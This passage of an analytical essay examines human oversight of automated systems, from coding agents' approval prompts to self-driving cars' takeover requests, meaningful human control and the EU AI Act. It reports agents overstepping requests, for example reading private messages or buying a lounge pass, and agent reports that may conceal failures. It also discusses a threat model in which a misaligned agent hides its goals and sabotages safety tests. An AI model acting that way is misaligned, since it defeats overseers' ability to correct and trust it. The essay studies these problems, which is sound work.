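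In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners after interviewing 18. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. People probably overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

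Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for everyone else was 67 per cent, which is not reliably different. This is dangerous because an action can do damage that never shows up in the code. For example, an agent's script could delete the finance team's table while the finished billing software may look perfect.

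Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness seems unlikely to cause carelessness, but these results suggest that warnings alone probably won't fix the problem.

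Some of the failures have already done damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to decide, with a few reports in both groups.

People do much better when they can understand the request. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. Nearly all of them allowed one of the seven, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which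 seems a reasonable choice. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68 per cent.

Plain language is only one possible reason for the contrast with 13.6 per cent. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions, which often reminded participants to stay alert, whereas a developer might see one dangerous request in a thousand. The session was also short, at about 11 minutes.

Yan's other two groups show how hard it is to fix the problem through design. In one, an automatic reviewer handled the safe actions and cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but participants blocked slightly less of the overreach. In the other, people wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach.

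### Hidden faults in finished work

Reviewing finished code should be easier than judging a command, because the reviewer can read the code, run it and take her time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a series of small tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The programmers had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

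The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed one, so asking them whether they were sure would have been almost useless. Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Skilled programmers caught more faults. People with more experience of AI agents did not, which is weak evidence against the hopeful reading of Anthropic's February figures.

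A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had plainly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second sample is tiny, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. If the result holds up, a single success is enough to make a reviewer less alert, and a good agent succeeds nearly all the time.

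Studies of real projects disagree about whether people approve agents' code with little scrutiny. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code by people. Salerno and colleagues cite other research in which changes co-written by AI got fewer comments and reached the finished product faster. More comments might also mean the code was worse. Neither measure shows how many faults the reviewers missed, which the laboratory study could count.

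Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 relied on this final review and rarely watched an agent at work. They also took shortcuts that miss silent faults, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct or assuming that the agent had done what its plan said.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues worry that agents outpace people and weaken their skills. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that a person gets worse at the job the longer she does it. Repeated approval requests add to the problem because tired people rely on quick habits. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies treat approvals as a sign of success and train new models on them, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

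The evidence for these quick habits is fairly good, and the fall in refusals during Anthropic's experiment fits it well. There is less evidence for lasting damage. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent. However, much of the research on fading skills concerns people who use AI to do a task. Someone who reviews code all day may lose practice at writing it while getting better at reviewing.

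They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it works through a long plan. The difference is real, but there is also some evidence that people adapt. Halfway through the silent-fault experiment, the programmers saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent faults before this and 51 per cent after it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that overseers get worse partly because nobody tells them what they have missed, which feedback could correct.

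A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Yan's results support both sides, since people coped fairly well with plain descriptions but still let through about 40 per cent of the overreach.

The third objection is that well-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that training on the preferences of tired people will not produce them. A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that machines check better than people do. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defends this version, arguing that human review of agents' code has become a formality that slows everyone down. It proposes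 that a second, independent agent review the code instead, with people stepping in only when that agent is uncertain or the stakes are high.

Anthropic's experiment supports this for obviously dangerous commands. But the person who steps in would then get only the rare and difficult cases, with no routine work to keep her informed, which is a purer form of Bainbridge's irony. A reviewing agent may also share the blind spots of the agent it checks, and it cannot report uncertainty it fails to detect. It is sensible for machines to do most of the routine checking, but this makes the remaining human role harder.

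### Handing AI companies' research to agents

The companies that sell agents also use them to develop the next generation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the handover of this development to agents into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

Agents already do much of the work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

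People directly review very little agent activity. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of it a week, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand records, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read roughly one record in every one to two million.

That fraction is a poor measure of safety by itself, because most of what agents do is trivial and people do not need to check all of it. Safety depends on whether the 50 are the right ones to check. Other AI systems filter and summarise the records before any person sees them, so someone who reads only what remains has little chance of discovering what the filters miss.

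People have handed decisions to agents least of all. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues interpret this to mean that decisions such as safety assessments are increasingly passing to agents. Their detailed account is more cautious. People still choose the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Leading research is very different from authorising a release, although a person who authorises one based on agents' work may add little judgement of her own.

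The pressure to remove people comes partly from simple arithmetic. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. If the waiting disappeared, the same work would take a fifth of the time:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

As the agents get faster, people account for a larger share of the delay, and each remaining human step seems to slow the process more. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to run the whole process without people by 2027 or 2028.

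Pistillo and colleagues mainly fear that a company will hand its research to a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent could influence the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to expose it, and the more capable successor could then do the same. This could happen only if an agent has such goals, hides them and has enough access to act on them, so it is much less certain than the decline in human review. But that decline would also make it harder to notice. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report to governments, using a common standard, how much reviewing and decision-making they have handed over.

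### How far the comparison with driving holds

The developer who returns from her meeting to find the agent stuck is in much the same position as the woman who looks up from her film. Both have lost track of what is going on, and both face demands that rarely arise, after long periods in which the machine has worked well without them.

An agent can usually wait for a person to respond, so the developer's takeover buffer can hardly be negative, yet people still approve dangerous commands. More time would have helped some of the drivers in the takeover experiments, but it does not help a supervisor who does not realise she needs it.

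Stopping is also a less reliable remedy for an agent than for a car. Stopping a car in its lane usually makes things safer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions sampled. A crash is irreversible too, but a driver can often see it coming, whereas an email that should not be sent looks much like one that should.

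Finally, a developer may have many agents to supervise, whereas a driver has only one car. If ten agents each send a request every ten minutes, she gets an average of one a minute and has to recall a different task each time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. This warning applies especially to someone supervising ten agents.

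### Who is liable for an approved action?

Suppose the developer approves the script and it wipes the company's billing records. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The UK Act's immunity does not cover the developer, because it protects only users of authorised vehicles. Ordinary law applies, and who is liable depends on who suffered the loss and on the terms of the contracts.

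Customers would normally claim against the subscription company, because it owes them the service and because employers in Britain and the United States are generally liable for their staff's carelessness at work. The company would gain little by blaming the agent. It might try to recover its losses from the agent's maker, but software contracts commonly limit such claims. An outsider with no contract might argue that the maker had designed the product carelessly, as the plaintiffs argued against Tesla in Florida.

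The approval is evidence mainly against the developer who gave it, because it is a timestamped record, under her name, of agreeing to the act that caused the harm. This makes her likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. The agent's maker will point to her click much as Tesla's supporters point to the driver's foot on the accelerator.

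Anthropic's experiment weakens that defence. If 86 per cent of people approve a clearly dangerous command, the developer can argue that she did what most people would have done, though a common mistake may still be careless. A maker that knows the figure will also struggle to argue that a permission prompt is an adequate safeguard.

In auto mode, the user may not click to approve an action. The user's last relevant choice is then the setting, which many users will never have chosen because it is the default. This makes the company look more responsible, since it designed the agent, the reviewer and the default. But a user who ignored the company's advice to check changes to live systems herself would share the blame.

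Some existing and proposed US state and federal legislation on advanced AI calls for companies to publish transparency and safety reports, as Pistillo and colleagues note. These reports could help an injured customer show what a maker knew about its agents and their supervisors. A court would still have to divide the loss among the person who approved the script, her employer and the company that built the agent, because a duty to report does not by itself establish who pays.

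## When is human supervision more than nominal?

Supervision is more than nominal when the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it, act in time, and reject the system's proposed action without being penalized. Drivers of Level 2 (partially automated) cars often don't meet all four conditions, and neither do developers who approve an AI agent's commands one after another. Even a supervisor who meets them all may catch fewer errors than an automatic check, in which case it makes more sense to give people control over the check.

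### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions was not enough. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole system, which for an automated car includes the people and roads around it.

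Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. In an example from *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, so the car should change lanes in a way she would call smooth. Other people's reasons count too. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does, from an intention to steer left to a society's wish for safe roads. The paper includes road signs and traffic rules because these express what road authorities and lawmakers want. So when the film-watcher's car misreads the cones and drives into the closed lane, it responds to neither the road authority's reasons nor her own wish to get home safely.

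People's reasons can conflict. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) describe a driver who is hurrying home and wants to ignore a stop sign. They hope an automated car would stop anyway. The theory does not specify whose reasons should take priority in such cases. Its supporters reasonably regard that as a decision for society, but this leaves engineers with a lot to settle.

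Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise her own moral responsibility for what it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain how a car can fail this condition when one party has the knowledge and another accepts the responsibility. The manufacturer knows the limits of the car and of its drivers, but uses the terms and conditions to pass all the responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts it but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to take over.

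### Scoring a car for tracing

Researchers at Delft University of Technology turned tracing into an assessment table, which Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe. It has a row for each of four aspects:

- A: whether anyone or anything is operating the vehicle
- B: how far a human is involved
- C: how well that human understands the system and can use it
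- D: how well that human understands her moral responsibility for it

Assessors score each person on a six-point scale and take the best score in each row. A row's result is the lower of that score and the result of the row above, so a low result near the top limits the results of all the rows below it. The result of row D is the final score.

The Delft researchers tried this on a car that either a human or the automation could drive. Rows A and B came out at 5 and 4 out of 5. For row C, the best score anyone earned for understanding the system was 2, so the calculation is:

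result of row C = the lower of 4 and 2 = 2

Row D also scored 2, so the final score was 2 out of 5. Someone or something was clearly driving the car, but nobody understood it well enough or fully grasped their own responsibility.

The scores are subjective judgements, and the scoring rule has a flaw. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, while the driver scores 1 for understanding and 5 for responsibility. This is the failure that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warned about. Because the table takes the best score in each row, it misses the problem:

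row by row: lower of (best of 5 and 1) and (best of 1 and 5) = 5

person by person: best of (lower of 5 and 1) and (lower of 1 and 5) = 1

Tracing requires one person to have both qualities, so assessors should first find each person's lower score and then look for the person whose lower score is highest.

### Drivers given a role they could not fulfil

Calvert and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to three crashes: the Uber crash in Tempe, a 2016 Tesla collision with a lorry's trailer in Florida that killed the Tesla's driver, and a 2018 Tesla collision with a parked police car in California. A chart of who was supposed to operate the controls shows no gap in any of the three crashes, because control could always pass back to the driver, even if the driver was not ready.

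The cars did not brake properly for what was in front of them, so they failed the tracking condition. The drivers could be expected to know that others would hold them responsible, but research on monitoring suggested that they could not monitor the system well or judge how well they could do so. The manufacturers knew the limits of their systems but mostly used disclaimers to avoid responsibility. Calvert and colleagues concluded that the drivers had a role they could not fulfil, and that nobody had meaningful control.

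This is more convincing about the supervisor's role than about the individual drivers. Three serious crashes cannot show how often supervisors succeed, and a driver who failed to act may still have been able to act, as Vasquez probably was in Tempe. For the California crash, Calvert and colleagues had only police statements reported in the media and did not know what the driver had been doing.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop where eleven experts thought that drivers' control at SAE Levels 2 and 3 was often not meaningful, partly because some drivers do not know which mode the car is in. This is professional opinion, not a measurement. The paper also says Level 3 drivers must stay vigilant at all times, which the SAE standard does not require.

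George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure control directly. They had 24 drivers in a simulator overtake slower traffic in a car that partly steered itself. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel. In the other, the driver got full control as soon as she applied a slight force. The more the driver and the car had pushed against each other, the less she felt that the car had understood her intentions. Drivers also felt less in control when the car resisted them, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go.

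These results are useful for designing a steering wheel, but they concern how much control people felt they had, and a car can feel cooperative while heading for a motorcyclist. The drivers were also young people from the university who knew that the automation might fail.

### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the supervisor instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if she has four things:

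- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, the risk and her options.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and then do it. Someone may lack this if she is exhausted, or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software fails here, however capable he is.

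On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how she does the job, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. It also follows that if a company gives a supervisor too little information to prevent a failure, she is not responsible for failing to prevent it, which is a welcome result for moral crumple zones. The account needs a qualification, though, because people can be to blame for losing self-control, as a driver is if she sets off exhausted and falls asleep.

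A supervisor's intentions can go wrong for ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must also check the hiring software for unfairness. If the only remedy is to interview applicants who look weaker, checking for unfairness conflicts with the manager's job of finding the best candidate. A developer has a similar conflict when she wants an agent to finish but is also supposed to stop it when necessary. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, although designers cannot rule out bad ones.

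Sterz and colleagues point out that a supervisor who has to file a report every time she overrides the machine may let a bad decision through, especially if she would struggle to explain her reasons. There is also some evidence that people feel less involved when they have no real choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

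### Can a duty to supervise do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that human supervision can be nominal. It examines 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes by itself, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. Others let officials depart from the recommendation, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

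The problem with human supervision, Green argues, is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more people being detained. Explanations of how an algorithm works did not reliably improve people's judgment, and sometimes made them trust the algorithm more when it was wrong.

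Rules for human supervision can also be contradictory. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score must never change the sentence, judges have no reason to consider it.

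Requiring oversight that does not work makes a bad system look safe and gives its owners someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The technology's suppliers blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigation was careless, but the investigators had not chosen the system. Similarly, telling drivers to supervise at all times can make an inadequate driving system seem acceptable.

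There are good replies to parts of this argument. People do sometimes catch a machine's errors. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by a screening tool, and Sterz and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and nobody can look up the right answer at the time. A driver can see a lorry. (That helps only up to a point, since the supervising drivers who hit the dummy car on the test track could see it too.)

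Any safeguard, including an automatic one, can create a false sense of security. This is another objection to Green's argument, but it supports Green's remedy, which is to make an agency produce evidence before it uses an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review the case. Green does not want to abolish human oversight. The demand for evidence is more persuasive than the pessimism about people, and it would apply just as well to a carmaker or an AI company as to a government agency.

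### What Article 14 demands

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 puts most of the burden on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the supervisor to:

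- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 14 therefore requires rather little of the supervisor herself. It lists what others must enable her to do, which is sensible because she usually has no say in the design.

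Sterz and colleagues analysed the text shortly before its final adoption and found that it covers power, knowledge and self-control fairly well but barely addresses intentions. They also noted that it requires supervisors to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. The requirement for a stop button is precise, but "properly understand" is vague, so standards bodies and courts will have to decide how much understanding is enough.

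The weakest item on the list is awareness of automation bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's work. A provider could meet the legal requirement by adding a warning that has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The later dates apply only if the postponement has become law. Article 14 does not directly govern self-driving cars or airliners, which the Act leaves to their own safety legislation. A coding agent that repairs billing software would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it either.

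### Four questions to ask about a supervisor

These accounts overlap enough to yield a short test. Under this test, supervision is more than nominal if the supervisor can notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and act in time to change what happens. She must also be able to refuse what the machine proposes, or the handover itself, without losing money, legal protection or her standing at work.

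Human supervision is more than nominal only if the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it, act in time, and refuse without being penalized. A person can notice an alarm without understanding what it means. To act in time, she needs controls that work and the presence of mind to use them. If she suffers each time she refuses, she will soon stop refusing. She needs all four conditions, so having plenty of time does not make up for not understanding the situation.

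| Supervisor | Notice? | Understand? | Act in time? | Refuse without penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | Only while she keeps watching | Often overestimates the car | Sometimes, if she was watching | Yes, she can switch it off |
| User-in-charge before a transition demand | No, and she need not | No | Only by luck | Partly: she may take over, but then answers for her own driving |
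| User-in-charge after a transition demand | Usually | Depends on the time allowed | Most can, but the slowest cannot | No, her immunity ends with the transition period |
| Airline pilot | Usually | Usually, but not in some rare failures | Usually | Generally yes |
| Developer approving an agent's actions | Only what the agent shows her | Often not | Yes, the agent normally waits | Formally yes, but refusing delays her own work |

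These are judgements about typical cases, and a particular car or company could do better or worse.

The user-in-charge fails nearly every part of the test while she watches her film. This is not a flaw in the UK Act, which does not treat her as a supervisor at that stage.

A transition demand changes the driver's position within seconds. Whether she can understand the road and act in time depends mainly on the length of the transition period, since most drivers in experiments respond within a few seconds but some take far longer. She also has no safe way to refuse. If she has been watching a film and feels too disoriented to drive, it may be best to let the car stop by itself. But she becomes answerable as a driver if the period runs out, which gives her a reason to take the wheel anyway.

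Pilots have the best results because they are trained, work with a colleague and monitor the automation as part of their job. Their weak point is understanding the automation, as it was for the crew of Air France 447. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) give another example, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They list among the causes that the pilots did not understand a new automatic control system or know that it was installed. Boeing told airlines about the system in a bulletin after the first crash, but this was evidently not enough for the second crew to save their aircraft.

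Unlike the driver, the developer has plenty of time but too little understanding. Reading more may not help, because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can conceal failures. But the same person can be a real supervisor when the agent asks about her company's refund rules and a nominal one when it asks her to approve a script.

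### When a machine checks better

A supervisor could pass the whole test and still make things worse, because the test measures whether she can do the job, not whether she does it better than a machine would.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. Its supervisor corrects 60 per cent of the errors, or 12, which sounds respectable. But she also overrides 3 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, which spoils about 29 of them. There are now 37 wrong decisions instead of 20. If every mistake matters equally, she improves the results only when

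h × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the machine's error rate, h is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of correct decisions she spoils. With these figures, she has to spoil fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the correct decisions. If the machine improves until it is wrong only twice in 1,000 decisions, her limit falls to about 0.12 per cent. The better the machine gets, the more restrained its supervisor has to be.

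A supervisor's mistakes rarely matter equally. A developer reviewing an automated system's commands may lose a minute by refusing a harmless one, but may lose the company's billing records by approving a destructive one. Her review could be worthwhile even if she refuses far too often. A judge who wrongly overrides a recommendation to release someone may keep that person in jail, so overriding too often is much harder to defend.

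An automatic check sometimes outperforms a person, as Anthropic's command reviewer did in its experiment and Volvo's standard braking system did in simulations of the Tempe crash. It would be a mistake to switch off such a check or leave it out just because a human is supposed to be in control.

Having both a person and a machine make a decision helps only if the person catches errors that the machine misses. Sterz and colleagues describe a cleverer way to divide the work. The machine produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the machine acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, limiting people's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

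Green argues that how much a person should be involved depends on the decision. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, the algorithm should mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If it involves competing aims or unusual circumstances, a person should mostly decide. Braking for a pedestrian needs almost no discretion, but deciding how a company should handle a customer's refund may need quite a lot. Green's view seems right, although a decision that looks routine can still turn out to need judgement.

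Keeping somebody responsible is a bad reason to retain a human supervisor where a machine does better, if her main contribution is to be available for blame. Meaningful human control does not require a person at the controls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that people can control a car through its design and the rules it follows, even if they never drive it. An automatic brake could therefore increase meaningful human control if somebody understands its limits, accepts responsibility for them and has the authority to withdraw it.

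The four questions then apply to the people in charge of the brake. They need to notice a pattern of missed hazards, work out the cause, act before many more people are hurt, and be able to recommend a recall without wrecking their careers. They have far more time than a driver does, but they still have to use it. Uber, for example, recorded its safety drivers but did not watch the recordings.

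## How should a system hand over control?

A car should alert the driver early, use a sound or vibration as well as a light, explain why she needs to take over, and stop safely if she does not respond. An AI agent should ask a specific question and put off anything it cannot undo until someone answers. These measures have drawbacks, and much of the evidence for those used in cars comes from alert volunteers in simulators. It is often better to design the system so that it never needs an urgent handover.

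### How much time to give

A fixed time budget gives the same number of seconds to a driver who is glancing at a map and to one who has her feet up on the seat. An adaptive time budget varies with the driver and the traffic:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from things it can measure, such as what the driver is doing and how busy the road is. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find out how long the buffer should be. They had 57 people each take over a simulated car nine times on a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, varying the amount of traffic and the difficulty of memory tasks. Every request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, and nobody hit anything.

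Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds were the most satisfied and hardly worried about an accident. They also braked and steered more gently than drivers with very short buffers. Most drivers said they would have liked more than seven seconds in total. Liang and colleagues used the drivers' answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

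Suppose the car predicts that the woman watching a film will need four seconds:

time budget = 4 + 5.30 = 9.3 seconds

At 70 miles an hour, the car has to make the request 291 metres before the cones. If she is holding a phone and the prediction is six seconds, she gets 11.3 seconds and the car needs 354 metres. The ten-second minimum in the UN regulation would satisfy the rule for any driver whose predicted takeover time is 4.7 seconds or less. The buffer also allows for bad predictions. If the car predicts four seconds and she takes eight, she has 1.3 seconds left.

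The evidence for a buffer of five to six seconds is weaker than it looks. Every request gave drivers seven seconds' warning, so only those who responded within one second had a six-second buffer. These quick responders may have driven better because they were more alert or because the road was emptier. The experiment also cannot show whether eight seconds would be better than six, because no driver could have an eight-second buffer.

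The rule has an odd jump in it too. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A straight line that Liang and colleagues fitted to the drivers' preferences avoids this:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

The rule matched drivers' preferences modestly better than a fixed budget of seven seconds, reducing the average error by 13 per cent. No one in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget.

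The main practical drawback is that the car must detect problems further ahead. It cannot give a slow driver 11 seconds if it detects the roadworks 200 metres away, and if another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car has to act immediately by itself. Adaptive budgets are therefore most useful when the car can detect the problem early, for example from a map.

### Getting the driver's attention

A warning light works only if the driver is looking towards it, and a driver watching a film may not be. This probably explains why people in the pooled experiments responded more than a second faster to a sound or vibration than to a light alone. A beep carries little information, though, so the car also needs words or a picture to explain what is wrong.

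For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, the car can ask the driver to take over in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people took over at motorway exits. Some requests came all at once, while others had three stages: information, a warning and then a command. The messages used speech, moving images or both.

With the staged requests, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, and they were better prepared when they did. They also trusted the car more and found the task less demanding. The benefits were greatest for women and for people who did nothing until the command. The benefit for late starters is encouraging, because a single request is least likely to work for them. However, some of the improvement presumably came from earlier notice, and 32 people is a small sample for comparing men with women.

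Staged warnings may teach drivers to ignore the first message, since it requires no action. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the first and second warnings. When the gap was nine seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. A car that announces the exit two minutes early may therefore also need to interrupt the film, or the driver could be absorbed in it again when the command comes.

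### Checking and training the driver

After making a request, the car must detect whether the driver is responding. A hand on the wheel is easy to detect but is weak evidence of a response, and regulators have been considering better tests. *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises changes proposed in May to a draft global regulation. One concerns whether the driver's gaze is on the area relevant to driving. Another, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, would require the user to be physically positioned to operate the controls, instead of requiring contact with the wheel.

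Gaze is a better sign of readiness than touch, but still an incomplete one. A camera can detect that the woman is looking at the cones, but not that she has worked out that her lane is closing. A carmaker could make the car keep control until she has both looked at the road and moved the wheel. But if the car has misread the cones and only she has noticed, any delay in accepting her steering could cause the crash. Monitoring is therefore a sensible way to decide when to strengthen the warning or begin stopping the car, but using it to lock her out calls for much more caution.

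Training might improve drivers' understanding, which a camera cannot measure. For *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) took eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority into real traffic jams to find out what a driving test should cover. Each sat behind a dummy steering wheel in the back of a Renault Espace, facing a live view of the road, while a hidden driver in front drove the car.

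The assessors could switch on the pretend automation when the traffic was moving at less than 60 kilometres an hour. An experimenter then triggered takeover requests, for example at roadworks, before tunnels or at random. An orange screen meant that the request was routine and a red one that it was urgent. The assessors described their thoughts aloud, and the researchers used a language model to identify five themes in the transcripts. A competent user should:

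- assess the surrounding traffic immediately
- understand why the car is handing over
- step in early to keep traffic flowing
- keep supervising while the automation drives
- be physically ready and know which mode the car is in

The assessors mostly stayed attentive even though they were allowed to look away. This is weak evidence that ordinary users would do the same, because there were only eight assessors, they watch other people drive for a living, and the sessions were short. They also had to talk about the drive, which probably kept them watching it.

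The fourth theme would be a bad basis for a British driving test. Examiners who failed candidates for looking away from the road would be enforcing a duty that the UK Act removes, and a court might later treat that duty as the standard of a careful user. It would be better to test how candidates respond to the request to take over, and to continue the test for a while after they take the wheel. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds to return to their normal pattern of watching the road ahead. They also cite road studies in which people took over faster after several rides, which supports including practice in the training as well as explaining the system.

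### When nobody takes over

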